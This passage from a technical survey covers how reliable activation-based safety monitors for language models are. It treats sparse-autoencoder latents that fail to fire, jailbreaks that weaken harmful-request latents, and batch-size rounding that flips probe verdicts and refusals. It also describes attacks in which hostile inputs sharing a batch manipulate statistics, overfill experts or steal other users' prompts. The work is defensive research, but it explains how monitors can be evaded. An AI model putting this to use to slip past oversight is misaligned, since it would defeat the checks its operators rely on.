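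Their remedy scores each latent by its activity across the whole batch and admits only the highest-scoring latents as candidates before applying BatchTopK. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, a narrow pool of candidates improved classification using only a few latents, and it increased the number of latents active on more than a tenth of tokens two- to threefold. Ordinary BatchTopK had the lowest reconstruction error.

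The evidence for the lottery itself is indirect. Oozeer and colleagues designed a test on artificial data, with weak and strong features that were rare or common, to see which ones each method recovers. BatchTopK explained about 99% of the variance, but their own method trained poorly, and they had not yet measured which features either method had recovered.

For a safety monitor, choosing a pool of latents by their activity across the batch may be worse than the problem it is meant to fix. A latent for nerve agents is probably inactive on nearly all text and strongly active on the few requests that matter. Ordinary BatchTopK favours such a latent, but the pool could exclude it.

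### Monitors built on latents

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) reports the most favourable result for latents as monitors. Munigety prompted GPT-2 Small with sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, stopping just before the recipient's name. Munigety trained an autoencoder with 1,024 latents on 2,000 such prompts and found ten latents that each responded strongly when one particular name was the recipient's. Each latent had an AUROC of 1.00 as a monitor for its name, and this did not change when Munigety used new places and objects or rephrased the sentence.

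Averaged over five of the latents, the false-positive rate rose from 1% on the original kind of prompt to 3% with new places and objects and 4% with the new phrasing, while the true-positive rate stayed at 100%. The latents still separated the two groups, so a higher alarm threshold could fix this. On a mixture of all three kinds of prompt, a threshold of 15 gave a true-positive rate of 99% and a false-positive rate that rounded to zero.

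The test was easy, though. The name never appeared in the negative prompts, so a simple text search could have told many of the prompts apart. The ten latents also didn't cover the general concept of a recipient. When Munigety tried eight names that were not in the training prompts, three other latents responded most strongly, so someone monitoring the original ten would have been watching the wrong ones. The autoencoder used a penalty on large latent values instead of TopK or BatchTopK, so the experiment doesn't test the fixed threshold either.

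Researchers often decide that a latent represents a concept because its decoder direction points the same way as the concept's direction in the activations. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tested whether such latents fire on inputs that contain the concept. In a small artificial model with 22 well-represented features, a good TopK autoencoder had a closely matching latent for every feature. Two of these latents did not fire on any of 500 inputs that contained their feature, although their directions matched almost perfectly.

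This happened because the model had stored two features as opposite directions along one line, and the autoencoder had learned one latent for the whole line. Since an active latent must be positive, it fired for one of the features and never for the other. Better training wouldn't help, because the latent already matched the line almost exactly.

Bal's abstract gives a much higher figure of up to 77% for matched features that never activate their latent. That figure is 17 of 22 features in a deliberately poor autoencoder, and only one of those 17 met Bal's own standard for a match. When Bal repeated the experiment under stricter control, 3 of 18 matched latents never fired. On Windows the count was 4 of 19, because one latent was so close to the cutoffs that a rounding difference between two builds of the same software changed the result. In a published autoencoder for GPT-2 Small, only 7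 of 83 concepts had a match, even by a looser standard. One of those seven latents never fired, but seven is too few to estimate a rate.

A latent can also fire on one wording of a text but not on another. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) averaged the activations over each text, found which latents of a TopK autoencoder were active, and checked whether they were still active after a paraphrase. On GPT-2 Small with k = 128, common latents stayed active about 96% of the time, but rare ones only 58.5%. On a larger held-out set of texts, the rate for rare latents was 46.7%.

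Raising k improved reconstruction but made rare latents less likely to survive a paraphrase. As k went from 32 to 128, the share that survived fell from 64.5% to 49.7%, averaged over three dictionary sizes. A larger k admits weaker latents, many of them just above the cutoff, where a small change in wording can push them below it. Among the active latents closest to the cutoff, 94% dropped out after a paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. A training method that penalizes such changes raised the survival rate from 46.7% to 55.5%.

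Some of these losses may be correct, since a latent that represents a particular word should stop firing when a paraphrase removes the word. Rare latents stayed active 93% of the time in Qwen2.5-1.5B but 65% in Gemma 2 9B. "Rare" here means active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs. Huang and colleagues left rarer latents out of these averages because they had too few examples, and a latent for a serious kind of misuse would probably be active on far less than 0.5% of inputs.

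All these losses happened within single inputs, because TopK selects latents for each input separately. A fixed threshold θ would remove the competition between latents, but a latent whose value is just above θ could still be lost in the same way. Huang and colleagues didn't test this.

Deliberate rewording may have a larger effect. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) examined 25 latents in Llama 3.1 8B that its method had selected for countering jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). All 25 became weaker when a jailbreak surrounded the harmful request, and only six fired on any of the jailbreak examples. A monitor for harmful requests might well have used some of these latents, although they are not a random sample.

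### Text unlike the training text

No published study seems to have counted how many latents a BatchTopK autoencoder activates, or how many firings it misses, when it applies its fixed threshold to text unlike its training text. The support for the threshold comes from comparisons of average reconstruction.

The nearest evidence is for TopK autoencoders, which *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested on newer web text, financial filings and prompts designed to make a model invent facts. The activations on these texts varied along different directions from the training activations, so the learned dictionary fitted them less well. On the prompts designed to make a model invent facts, replacing GPT-2 Small's activations with the reconstructions changed the model's prediction loss by 0.041. Realigning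 the decoder with about 2,000 unlabelled activation vectors from the new text reduced this change to 0.002.

This repair would not help a monitor that reads the latents. It adjusts the decoder but not the encoder, so the same latents fire with the same values as before. Lim and colleagues present this as an advantage because it keeps the original latents intact, but a latent that failed to fire on the new text still fails to fire.

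Developers could make the missing measurement fairly easily by running the autoencoder on medical notes, computer code or another language and comparing the average number of values above θ with k. A large difference would show that the threshold no longer fits, but a single latent could still be silent when the average is normal. To find such a latent, they would need to look at its values on text that contains its concept, before σ removes the low ones. If those values are clearly higher than on other text but still below θ, the threshold is too high for that latent. If they are no higher than usual, the encoder isn't detecting the concept in this text, and lowering θ would only add false alarms.

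A monitor that uses a single latent can also avoid θ. Before σ is applied, the latent's value is a weighted sum of the activations, as in a linear probe. The monitor can compare this sum with its alarm threshold, so a value of 3 stays 3 instead of becoming 0. It could also detect the second feature in Bal's opposite pairs, which should give the latent a strongly negative value.

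## Measurements on language models under different serving configurations

In exact arithmetic, a language model with RMSNorm and a probe with frozen statistics would give a request the same score in every batch. On a real server, the score often varies between batches because batch size affects rounding errors.

### Why the order of addition matters

Rounding can make a sum depend on the order in which a computer adds its terms. If a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. The same thing happens in a language model, whose sums use binary digits and have thousands of terms.

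*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from Thinking Machines Lab, explains why the order changes on a server. For language models, the unpredictable order in which a graphics processor's parallel cores finish is mostly not the cause, although many people had blamed it. When the lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times, the results were identical to the last bit.

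The order changes because kernels, the low-level routines that do the arithmetic, adapt to the shape of the batch. If a batch has many rows, each core can add up whole rows by itself. With only a few rows, that would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each row's sum among several cores and then adds the partial results. The same request may therefore have its numbers added in a different order at a quiet time than at a busy one. This affects matrix multiplication, attention and even RMSNorm, which uses only one token's activations at a time.

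*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) points out that a token's result depends on how the kernel groups that token's own additions, and not on the values of the other tokens in the batch. Other requests affect rounding through their number and length. A batch full of harmful requests can pull a score down under batch normalization, but rounding doesn't have this effect.

Some changes in batch size have no effect on the output. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports groups of batch sizes that gave exactly the same output in vLLM, though such groups became rarer as sequences grew longer.

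### How a rounding error becomes a different answer

To choose the next token, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Greedy decoding involves no randomness and takes the token with the highest logit. A tiny error in the logits changes the choice only if the top two are almost tied.

*BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports one such case. At the 280th step of an answer, a logit changed from 24.625 to 24.5, the next value down in the number format bfloat16, and a different token then had the highest logit. The cause was an attention routine that gave varying results even for a single prompt run on its own, so batch size is not the only source of such errors. Whatever the source, every later token builds on the one that changed.

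Thinking Machines Lab asked a model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) compared batched runs of five models with a reference run and stopped counting at the first difference in each answer. Between 0.3% and 1.3% of the counted tokens changed. The rate for Llama-3.1-8B on maths problems was 0.48%. If each token independently had this chance of changing, about 38% of 100-token answers would differ somewhere.

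Chu and colleagues also checked whether rounding errors build up over a long answer. They compared the keys and values from two runs, which are the activations that a model stores so that later tokens can attend to earlier ones. The distance between the runs stayed small and roughly constant while the text was the same, then jumped about fortyfold in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B at the first different token. Rounding noise should therefore be little greater for a monitor that reads the 500th token than for one that reads the fifth, if the text hasn't changed.

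Changes in the output's wording often don't affect the outcome. *Detent* (Xin, Feng et al., 2026) reports that changing only the load on SGLang, another serving engine, changed the model's answers on 33 of 1,319 school maths problems (2.5%). Qi and colleagues tested 188 requests that called for an external tool, and two produced a different call when the shape of the batch changed.

### Verdict flips in 768 probes

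Khatri measured how this affects activation monitors, using Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. The 768 probes classified either sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, or text messages as spam or not spam. Some probes were linear, and others had one or three hidden layers. Each read one of four layers at one of four positions: the last token of the prompt, or the 5th, 10th or 20th generated token.

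Khatri trained every probe on activations from batches of 4, then tested it with batches of 4, 8 and 16 and in up to three number formats (32-bit, float16 and bfloat16). Float16 and bfloat16 both use 16 bits, but bfloat16 can represent much larger numbers, with three fewer binary digits of precision.

In bfloat16, changing the batch size moved the prompt activations by about 1% of their length in the two larger models and by 0.5% in Gemma. In float16 they moved about an eighth as far, as expected from the format's three extra binary digits of precision. For Gemma, changing only the batch size in bfloat16 moved the activations slightly more than converting the model from 32-bit arithmetic to bfloat16 did. A developer who validates a monitor in the right number format but with the wrong batch size has therefore not removed most of the noise.

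Khatri then applied final-layer probes to pairs of runs over the same test examples and compared the verdicts on each example. The runs in each pair differed in batch size, number format or both.

| Token that the probe read | All verdicts that flipped | Flips where the text matched | Flips where the text diverged | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 points |
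| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 points |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 points |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 points |

"Diverged" here means that the two runs had different tokens at one or more of the positions Khatri checked, up to the 20th. At the prompt, the text was identical in both runs even for these examples, and the probe's verdicts rarely changed. On examples whose text matched throughout, the flip rate never exceeded 0.15%. Almost all the flips at later tokens came from examples where the model had generated different text in the two runs.

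The rate on diverged text seems to rise mainly because more of the examples had diverged by later tokens, not because probes became less reliable on such text. Only a third had diverged by the fifth token. If the others flipped as rarely as matching text, probes on text that had already diverged flipped about 11% of the time at the fifth token, not much less than at the twentieth.

Rounding rarely moves a probe's score across the threshold directly. Instead, it changes which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, the model continues with different text, and the probe scores the activations of that text. When Khatri changed only the batch size in bfloat16, the first generated token changed for 2.1% of examples and the token at position 20 changed for 25%.

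The overall figure of 2.76% pools several kinds of change, and the number format makes a large difference.

| What differed between the two runs | Flips at the prompt | Flips at the 20th generated token |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size only, 32-bit | 0 | 0 |
| Batch size only, float16 | 0.018% | 0.63% |
| Batch size only, bfloat16 | 0.143% | 3.63% |
| 32-bit in one run, bfloat16 in the other | 0.117% | 4.37% |

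In 32-bit arithmetic, none of the 201,960 verdicts flipped when only the batch size changed. In bfloat16, which many servers use, about one verdict in 28 flipped at the twentieth token. Verdicts were much more stable in float16, but Gemma's activations were too large for that format, so most of the values Khatri stored for Gemma were not valid numbers and Khatri had to exclude them.

### Why accuracy and AUROC hardly change

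At the twentieth token, 2.76% of verdicts flipped, but accuracy changed by an average of just 0.31 percentage points. With two classes, every flip either corrects an error or creates one. Out of 1,000 verdicts, about 28 would flip. If 15 or 16 of those went from right to wrong and the rest from wrong to right, accuracy would fall by about 0.3 percentage points. The flips in Khatri's experiment were almost evenly split between the classes, with 6,671 in one direction and 6,813 in the other.

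AUROC changed even less, by at most 0.05 percentage points. It depends only on how the scores of the two classes are distributed. If two spam messages exchange scores, AUROC stays the same, although both verdicts may flip. Khatri found that diverged text was no harder for the probes to classify than matching text, so the overall distribution of scores looked similar in both runs even though many individual scores changed. The true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1% also changed by no more than 0.34 points.

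These results are reassuring for an operator who wants to know how many alarms to expect, but less so for anyone who has to explain or reproduce a particular alarm, because the same request may not trigger it again.

A verdict can flip without the monitor being wrong. If the monitor classifies the model's own answer, the model may give two answers that require different verdicts. In Khatri's tests, however, the correct label depended only on the prompt. A review is positive whatever the model writes after it, so one of two conflicting verdicts had to be wrong.

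### What these tests leave out

Sentiment and spam are easy for a probe, and every type of probe had an accuracy above 90% on the spam task. On harder tasks, more inputs have small margins, so the same rounding error could flip more verdicts. There is a sign of this in the study, where accuracy at the generated tokens changed nearly twice as much for film reviews as for spam.

Khatri's probes also made ordinary two-way decisions, whereas a safety monitor might use a threshold that flags only 1% of harmless requests, or 10,000 false alarms per million. If 0.14% of the verdicts on a million harmless requests flipped between runs, in equal numbers each way, 700 of those false alarms would disappear and 700 new ones would appear. Nobody has measured whether verdicts flip more or less often at such a threshold than at one in the middle of the range.

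The experiment used batches of 4 to 16, which are small for a busy service. It didn't include batches of one, although developers often test prompts one at a time. This could matter because, according to Thinking Machines Lab, the fastest kernels for a batch of one usually don't use the processor's matrix units, which is a bigger change than going from 4 to 16. The three models were dense, with no experts to route tokens to, and none had more than 8 billion parameters. Khatri also warns that the perfect result in 32-bit arithmetic was obtained on particular kernels and processors and might not hold on others.

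Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) extend the evidence to single requests in *Same Text, Different Prediction*. They trained 180 small text classifiers and ran each under many serving conditions. In 32-bit arithmetic, changing the shape of the batch changed no labels, as in Khatri's tests. In bfloat16, it shifted up to 56.7 percentage points of probability between classes. Labels changed mainly where the top two classes were nearly tied, but many scores moved without changing the label. This matters for monitors with a high threshold, because a score that falls from 0.99 to 0.70 keeps the same label at a threshold of 0.5 but no longer triggers an alarm at 0.9.

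The largest effect came from padding, not rounding. To process texts of different lengths together, the software adds blanks to the shorter ones until they match the longest. In classifiers based on GPT-2, the blanks came first and were counted when the model numbered the words. A longer text in the batch therefore shifted the position number of every word in the shorter texts, and about one label in five changed. Numbering only the real words fixed this. Qwen3, a newer model that represents positions differently, was unaffected.

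### Refusals under load

The same mechanism could affect whether a model refuses a harmful request, and therefore what a monitor has to evaluate. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, by Sahil Kadadekar, combines four studies of this possible effect. The later results mostly reduced the concerns raised by the early ones.

In the first study, Kadadekar gave three small models the same prompts in batches of 1 to 32. Labels from an automatic scorer changed on 0.51% of safety prompts but only 0.14% of ordinary ones, such as knowledge and reasoning questions. Kadadekar then read 63 of the changed answers and judged only 17 to be real changes in behaviour. In most of the others, the model had phrased a refusal differently and the scorer had mislabelled it. The corrected rate for safety prompts was about 0.16%, close to the uncorrected rate for ordinary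 prompts, though it rests on one reviewer's judgement.

The second study covered 15 models and found no general tendency for answers to safety prompts to change more often than answers to ordinary ones. The ratio between the two rates was 0.94. The rate of changed answers on safety prompts ranged from 0% to 2.39% across models. The type of safety training did not predict which models were fragile, but models whose answers changed more often under batching also changed their refusals more often, with a correlation of 0.91. An operator could therefore screen a model by counting changed answers on harmless prompts.

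In the third study, Kadadekar kept the batch size at eight, varied the other requests in the batch, and found no overall effect. This fits the rounding explanation, under which the content of the other requests shouldn't matter, but the test was weak. The smallest effect it could detect was 4.7 percentage points, about 30 times the corrected rate from the first study. Kadadekar could confirm in only 22.1% of cases that the requests had shared a batch.

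In this test, 28 of the 31 changes in refusal were towards an unsafe answer, but across the 15 models, 159 changes were towards refusing and 81 towards complying. The direction seems to depend on the model and the test, so neither count is a good predictor of whether load makes a new model more or less safe.

The last study, with batch-invariant kernels, gives the best evidence that rounding caused the changes, at least on the system tested. Kadadekar took 55 prompts whose labels had changed before and reran them on one type of processor. Twenty-two labels changed with vLLM's standard kernels, but no label or answer text changed with its batch-invariant kernels. Kadadekar had selected the prompts for their instability, so 22 out of 55 is not an estimate of how often refusals change.

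### Scales shared across a batch

Some servers add a much stronger dependence on the other requests when they compress activations to save time. Quantization to 8-bit integers represents every activation by one of 256 levels. Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Quantamination*, describe a common way to choose the spacing between levels while the model runs:

spacing = (largest activation − smallest activation) / 255

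If the software takes the largest and smallest values over the whole batch, one request with extreme activations widens the spacing between levels for all the others. Suppose a request's activations run from −2 to 3.1. When it is processed alone, the spacing is 0.02 and an activation of 0.34 stays 0.34. If the largest activation in another request in the batch is 49, the spacing becomes 0.2 and the 0.34 becomes 0.4. If it is 508, the spacing becomes 2 and the 0.34 becomes 0.

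When requests share a scale, or when an expert may take only a limited number of tokens, the output for one request depends on the content of the others, as it does with batch normalization. Batch-invariant kernels would not remove this dependence, because they only fix the order of the additions. Xin and colleagues state that their method works if each request's output is, mathematically, a function of that request alone, which is not true in either case.

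Whether a server shares scales across tokens depends on its settings. Foerster and colleagues reported in April 2026 that vLLM shared them by default when it quantized activations to an 8-bit floating-point format on the fly. SGLang offered shared scales as an option, while the general-purpose libraries ONNX Runtime and PyTorch used them by default. For 8-bit integers, language-model engines normally computed a separate scale for each token, which removes the batch dependence and can also be faster and more accurate.

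Kasa and colleagues tested the effect on classifiers of replacing a fixed scale with one that the software recomputed for each batch. For one kind of classifier, which compares how probable the text is under each class, 4 of 192 labels changed and one score moved by 0.84. No labels changed for classifiers based on BERT. Neither group tested activation probes, and Khatri's models were not quantized, so the flip rates above don't cover probes on quantized models. A fixed scale is also batch-independent, but like any frozen value it can become outdated.

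### The cost of batch-invariant kernels

Batch-invariant kernels remove both kinds of flip, since neither the activations nor the text can change with the load, but they have been slower than normal kernels. In Thinking Machines Lab's first demonstration, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with vLLM's normal kernels and 55 seconds with the invariant ones, or 42 seconds after some improvement.

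SGLang adopted the approach later the same month, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes. vLLM also has a batch-invariant mode. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's version reduced throughput by 24% to 36% on large offline jobs. It also slowed requests that didn't require repeatable output. With 11 requests in progress, the server produced 931 tokens per second in normal mode but 415 if a single request required repeatable output.

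Recent work has considerably reduced the slowdown from batch invariance. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant once chosen, and that results vary because engines choose different kernels or settings for different batches. Their system fixes those choices in advance for the expected traffic. In tests with a dense 70-billion-parameter model and a mixture-of-experts model, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the normal engines, while the engines' own deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models, describes batch-invariant kernels as part of the models' standard software and calls their overhead in text generation negligible.

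Another approach keeps the shape of the batch constant instead of changing the kernels. *CoRun* (2026) uses the fact that many kernels give a request the same result in any position, as long as the total shape is the same. Qi and colleagues pad each request to one of a few fixed widths and use a fixed number of requests per batch. This took less than 1% longer than ordinary batching in PyTorch and was more than twice as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode. However, it guarantees the same result only for the chosen batch size, so developers would need to validate the monitor with that size too.

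Operators also have to check that a batch-invariant mode works on their hardware. vLLM's *batch invariance* page lists NVIDIA processors of compute capability 8.0 or higher as supported. But in *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, monishver11 traced an intermittently failing vLLM test on NVIDIA L4 processors to a failure of batch invariance, even though batch-invariant mode was on.

Running the whole model in 32-bit arithmetic prevented every flip in Khatri's tests, but it doubles the memory needed for the weights compared with a 16-bit format. Chu and colleagues timed a compromise that keeps the weights in 16 bits and converts them for the largest computations. This method increased the running time by between 133% and 374%.

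### Checking only the doubtful steps

Since most tokens are the same in every batch, a server can generate text at full speed and check it afterwards. Gond and colleagues' system recomputes a short stretch of generated tokens at a time, always in the same shape. If a token differs from the recomputed one, the server discards it and everything after it, then continues from the corrected text. More than half of the requests needed no correction. The server checks only the requests that need repeatable output, so it still produced 911 tokens per second in a test where one of 11 requests needed it.

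Chu and colleagues save more time by checking a token only if the top two logits are close. For Llama-3.1-8B, they checked 18.56% of tokens and reproduced every answer in their tests. This added 29.0% to the running time, compared with 64.6% for checking every token. But the cutoff for "close" is another threshold that developers must tune for each model. For one reasoning model, the method had to check half of all tokens and was slower than checking them all.

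These systems aim to make generated text repeatable, which removes the main cause of flips in a monitor that reads generated tokens but doesn't make the monitor's scores identical. When Chu and colleagues' method skips a check, the activations still come from the ordinary batch, so a probe could flip at about the 0.15% rate that Khatri found for matching text. A monitor attached to Gond and colleagues' system could avoid these flips too by reading the activations from the checking pass.

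The same idea would work for the probe's own score. By the margin condition, rounding can flip a verdict only if the score is close to the threshold. An operator could therefore measure how far rounding moves the scores, set a band around the threshold somewhat wider than that, and recompute only the requests whose scores fall inside it, one at a time and in a fixed format. For prompts, this should remove nearly all the flips with little extra computation.

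### Re-encoding text and reporting agreement

Khatri suggests that monitors could re-encode generated text before scoring it. The server would wait until the answer is complete, run the text through the model again under fixed conditions, and pass the resulting activations to the probe. The verdict would then depend only on the text, so an auditor with the stored text and the same software could reproduce it.

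Re-encoding does not solve the larger problem, which is that the model may write a different answer under a different load, giving the probe different text to read. In Khatri's data, re-encoding would remove the 0.15% of flips on matching text but not the 12.9% on diverged text. Re-encoding also requires a finished answer, so it cannot stop one halfway through. Developers who use it should also set the alarm threshold on re-encoded activations, because a model groups its additions differently when it processes a finished text than when it writes one token by token.

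An operator can test any remedy for per-example agreement by running the same inputs under two serving configurations and counting how many verdicts differ. This needs no labels, so it can use ordinary traffic. If the monitor reads generated text, the operator should count examples whose text matched separately from those whose text diverged, because the two cases need different remedies.

The sample has to be large because flips at the prompt are rare. At Khatri's rate of 0.143% for bfloat16, a test on 500 prompts would most likely find one flip or none. To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of verdicts flip, an operator would need about 3,000 examples with no flips.

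Agreement also doesn't show whether the verdicts are right. A monitor that never raises an alarm has perfect agreement between runs, and for a similar reason Kasa and colleagues excluded the 22 of their 180 classifiers that were hardly better than guessing. When alarms are rare, even a useful monitor has high agreement because many inputs are far from the threshold. The share of alarms that recur in the second run is then more informative. In the example with 10,000 false alarms, 99.86% of the verdicts on harmless requests agree, but only 93% of the alarms recur.

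## Tests in which a hostile input shares the batch

Researchers have tested attacks that exploit batch statistics, expert capacity limits and shared quantization scales, all of which depend on the content of the other requests in the batch. These tests used image classifiers and small or modified language models. An attacker has little control over rounding errors, which don't depend on that content.

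### Manipulating batch statistics

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, attacked image classifiers that recompute their normalization statistics from each test batch. The attacker placed some malicious images in a batch of 200 to try to make the classifier give a particular wrong label to somebody else's unaltered image. The attacker knew the network's parameters and could read the whole batch, as a malicious insider might. The table shows how often this worked when the classifier used batch statistics and made no other changes.

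| Test images | 2.5% malicious | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | not tested | 25.9% | 55.5% | 92.8% |
| CIFAR-100-C | not tested | 46.8% | 93.7% | 100% |
| ImageNet-C | 80.8% | 99.5% | 100% | not tested |

The attack also worked on five methods that update the network as well as its statistics. When 5% of the images were malicious, success rates across all six methods ranged from 92.8% to 99.5% on ImageNet-C, but only from 23.2% to 25.9% on CIFAR-10-C.

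An attacker could also raise the error rate on the other images in general. When 10% of the ImageNet-C images were malicious, the error rate on the rest rose from 47.8% to 79.0%. Even when the changes to the malicious images were almost invisible, 32 such images out of 200 were enough for nearly every targeted attack on ImageNet-C to succeed.

Wu and colleagues suspect that networks with more batch normalization layers are easier to attack. With 20% malicious images on CIFAR-10-C, the attack succeeded 92.8% of the time against a network with 28 of these layers and 79.1% of the time against one with 16, though the two networks also differ in other ways. A monitor with only one such layer might be harder to manipulate, but they didn't test one.

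Frozen statistics block this attack completely but lead to more errors on damaged images. As a compromise, Wu and colleagues blended training and batch statistics and used only training statistics in the last few layers. Together, these measures roughly halved the attack's success rate on an ordinary network, with little loss of accuracy. Wu and colleagues warn that an attacker with more malicious images could still succeed.

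### Replacing the mean with the median

An attacker can move a batch's mean arbitrarily far with one extreme value, but needs to control at least half the batch to move the median beyond the range of the benign values. *MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) therefore normalizes with the batch's median instead of its mean.

| Test images | Malicious share | Success with the mean | Success with the median | Error without attack, mean | Error without attack, median |
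|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 20% | 83.9% | 19.2% | 14.9% | 15.2% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 20% | 91.8% | 2.8% | 40.1% | 40.8% |
| ImageNet-C | 10% | 97.8% | 0.4% | 66.6% | 69.6% |

The median protects less as the attacker's share of the batch grows. On CIFAR-10-C, 40% malicious images raised the attack success rate against the median to 38.3%. The share seems to matter more than the batch size. When the attacker held about 20% of the batch (about three images in a batch of 16), attacks on ordinary batch statistics succeeded 84% to 88% of the time at every batch size from 16 to 200.

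A running average that starts from the training statistics and changes slowly also reduced the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10-C, to 18.2% alone and 8.7% when combined with the median. Attacking every batch instead of just one did not raise the success rate against the running average (16.1%).

The median may protect a monitor less well than a classifier, because Park and colleagues use it only for the centre. They still calculate the spread by averaging the squared distances from that centre, and one extreme value can inflate this average without limit. In the earlier example, a harmful request with a reading of 3, batched with readings of 1, 2 and 2, scores 1.41 and triggers an alarm at a threshold of 1. If a fifth request has a reading of 12, the harmful one scores −0.25 with ordinary batch statistics and 0.22 with the median, so the monitor misses it either way. A classifier can sometimes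 tolerate smaller scores as long as the right class still scores highest, but a monitor compares its score with a fixed threshold. Park and colleagues also tried a median for the spread, which gave a strong defence but made the classifier substantially less accurate.

### Attacks on selected inputs

Even an operator without labels can easily notice when many images are forced into one class. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*, studied an attacker who wants only images with a chosen visual pattern to be misclassified and the other predictions to look normal. This attacker has a copy of the original model but can't see other users' images and doesn't know how the service adapts the model. This is much more realistic than the insider's position, although the attacker must still get the pattern onto the target images and have inputs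 in the same batch.

The attack succeeded about 90% of the time. The rate ranged from 79% to 96% on CIFAR-10-C and from 88% to 97% on ImageNet-C, depending on the pattern and the adaptation method. Without an attack, it was less than 4%. The overall mix of predicted labels stayed close to normal. If a similar attack worked on a monitor, an operator who watched only the total number of alarms might not notice it.

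Existing defences did poorly. The median-based method still let through about 80% of attacks. Nguyen and Nguyen explain that it mainly makes successful inputs hard to compute, which an attacker can avoid by preparing them on the original model. Filters that discard inputs on which the network is uncertain also failed, because the network was unusually confident about the malicious ones. Averaging the network's weights over time worked best. About 13% of attacks succeeded against it, but a simple change to the malicious inputs raised that to about 41%.

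All the adaptation methods in these tests also update the network, so the results don't show how much of the effect came from the statistics alone. A monitor that never changes after deployment would avoid any part of the effect that came from those updates.

### Overfilling an expert

In a mixture-of-experts model, users' tokens compete for places if each expert accepts only a limited number. A common formula for the limit is

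limit = C × k × (tokens in the batch) / (number of experts)

Here k is the number of experts per token, and C is the slack. With C = 1, every expert has just enough room for an equal share. With 96 tokens, eight experts and k = 2, an equal share is 24 tokens.

A common procedure goes through the batch in order and assigns each token to the expert that the router scores highest, then repeats this for second choices. If an expert is full, the token may go to another expert or lose that assignment. Inputs late in the batch are most likely to be affected, but even the first input can lose a second choice to another input's first choice.

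Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, showed that an attacker can exploit a limit on how many tokens each expert processes. They added a limit of 38 tokens per expert to Mixtral-8×7B, an openly available model that has no such limit. The attacker controlled seven of the eight inputs in the batch, put the target last and could see the model's output scores. The target was the prompt "Solve the following equation: 1+1=". Before the attack, the model gave "2" a probability of 25.9% and "1" about 20%. The attacker's inputs eventually filled one expert, a token from the target lost its place there, and "1" became the most likely answer.

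The demonstration is very small. The original answer had only a narrow lead, and when Hayes and colleagues reused the same malicious inputs with two other sums, only one answer changed. The attack failed when the target came first in the batch or when each expert had room for at least half the batch's tokens.

Another of their tests is more relevant to monitors because it targeted the routing rather than the answer. With a limit of 20 tokens, six of the target's 12 tokens initially went to one expert in the first mixture-of-experts layer. The attacker excluded all six. A probe in a later layer would have received different activations for those tokens whether or not the answer changed.

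Removing the limit stops the attack. Hayes and colleagues also suggest raising the limit, randomizing the order within each batch, or choosing experts at random in proportion to the router's scores. Each of these stopped their attack, but none guarantees protection. The two random methods can also make a monitor's score for the same request vary between runs, even when nobody is attacking. For sensitive requests, Hayes and colleagues propose running the batch twice in different orders and investigating any large difference. An operator could compare the monitor's scores in the same way.

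### Routing that depends on the batch by design

It is unclear how many of today's large models can drop tokens in service. Hayes and colleagues wrote in 2024 that many mixture-of-experts models limited how many tokens each expert could process and used order-dependent routing. Other models are designed not to drop tokens, but serving software can add a limit later, so an operator has to check the configuration to know whether tokens can be dropped.

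Expert-choice routing depends on the batch even more directly. Each expert selects the highest-scoring tokens from the whole batch, so whether it selects a token always depends on the other tokens' scores. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, used this dependence to read another user's input. They cut Mixtral down to two layers, added expert-choice routing and recovered 996 of 1,000 common English words. The attacker had a copy of the model, controlled the order of the batch and could send the victim's input through repeatedly. The researchers also rounded the router's weights to make ties more likely. Their experiment shows that the dependence can carry detailed information, but they didn't measure whether classifications changed.

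Newer proposals make routing depend on the batch to save time. The server must load every expert that any token in the batch needs, and according to *XShare* (2026), a batch of 64 tokens can need 95% of the experts. *XShare* and *BASE* (2026) both select experts based on the whole batch. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (Oncescu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lets tokens reuse experts already loaded for other tokens. With batches of 16, this cut time in the mixture-of-experts layers by 39% for one Qwen3 model and 15% for a larger one, with no statistically significant loss of accuracy.

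Stable accuracy doesn't imply stable activations, however, so a developer who adopts such a method should validate the monitor again with it switched on.

### Shared scales and altered models

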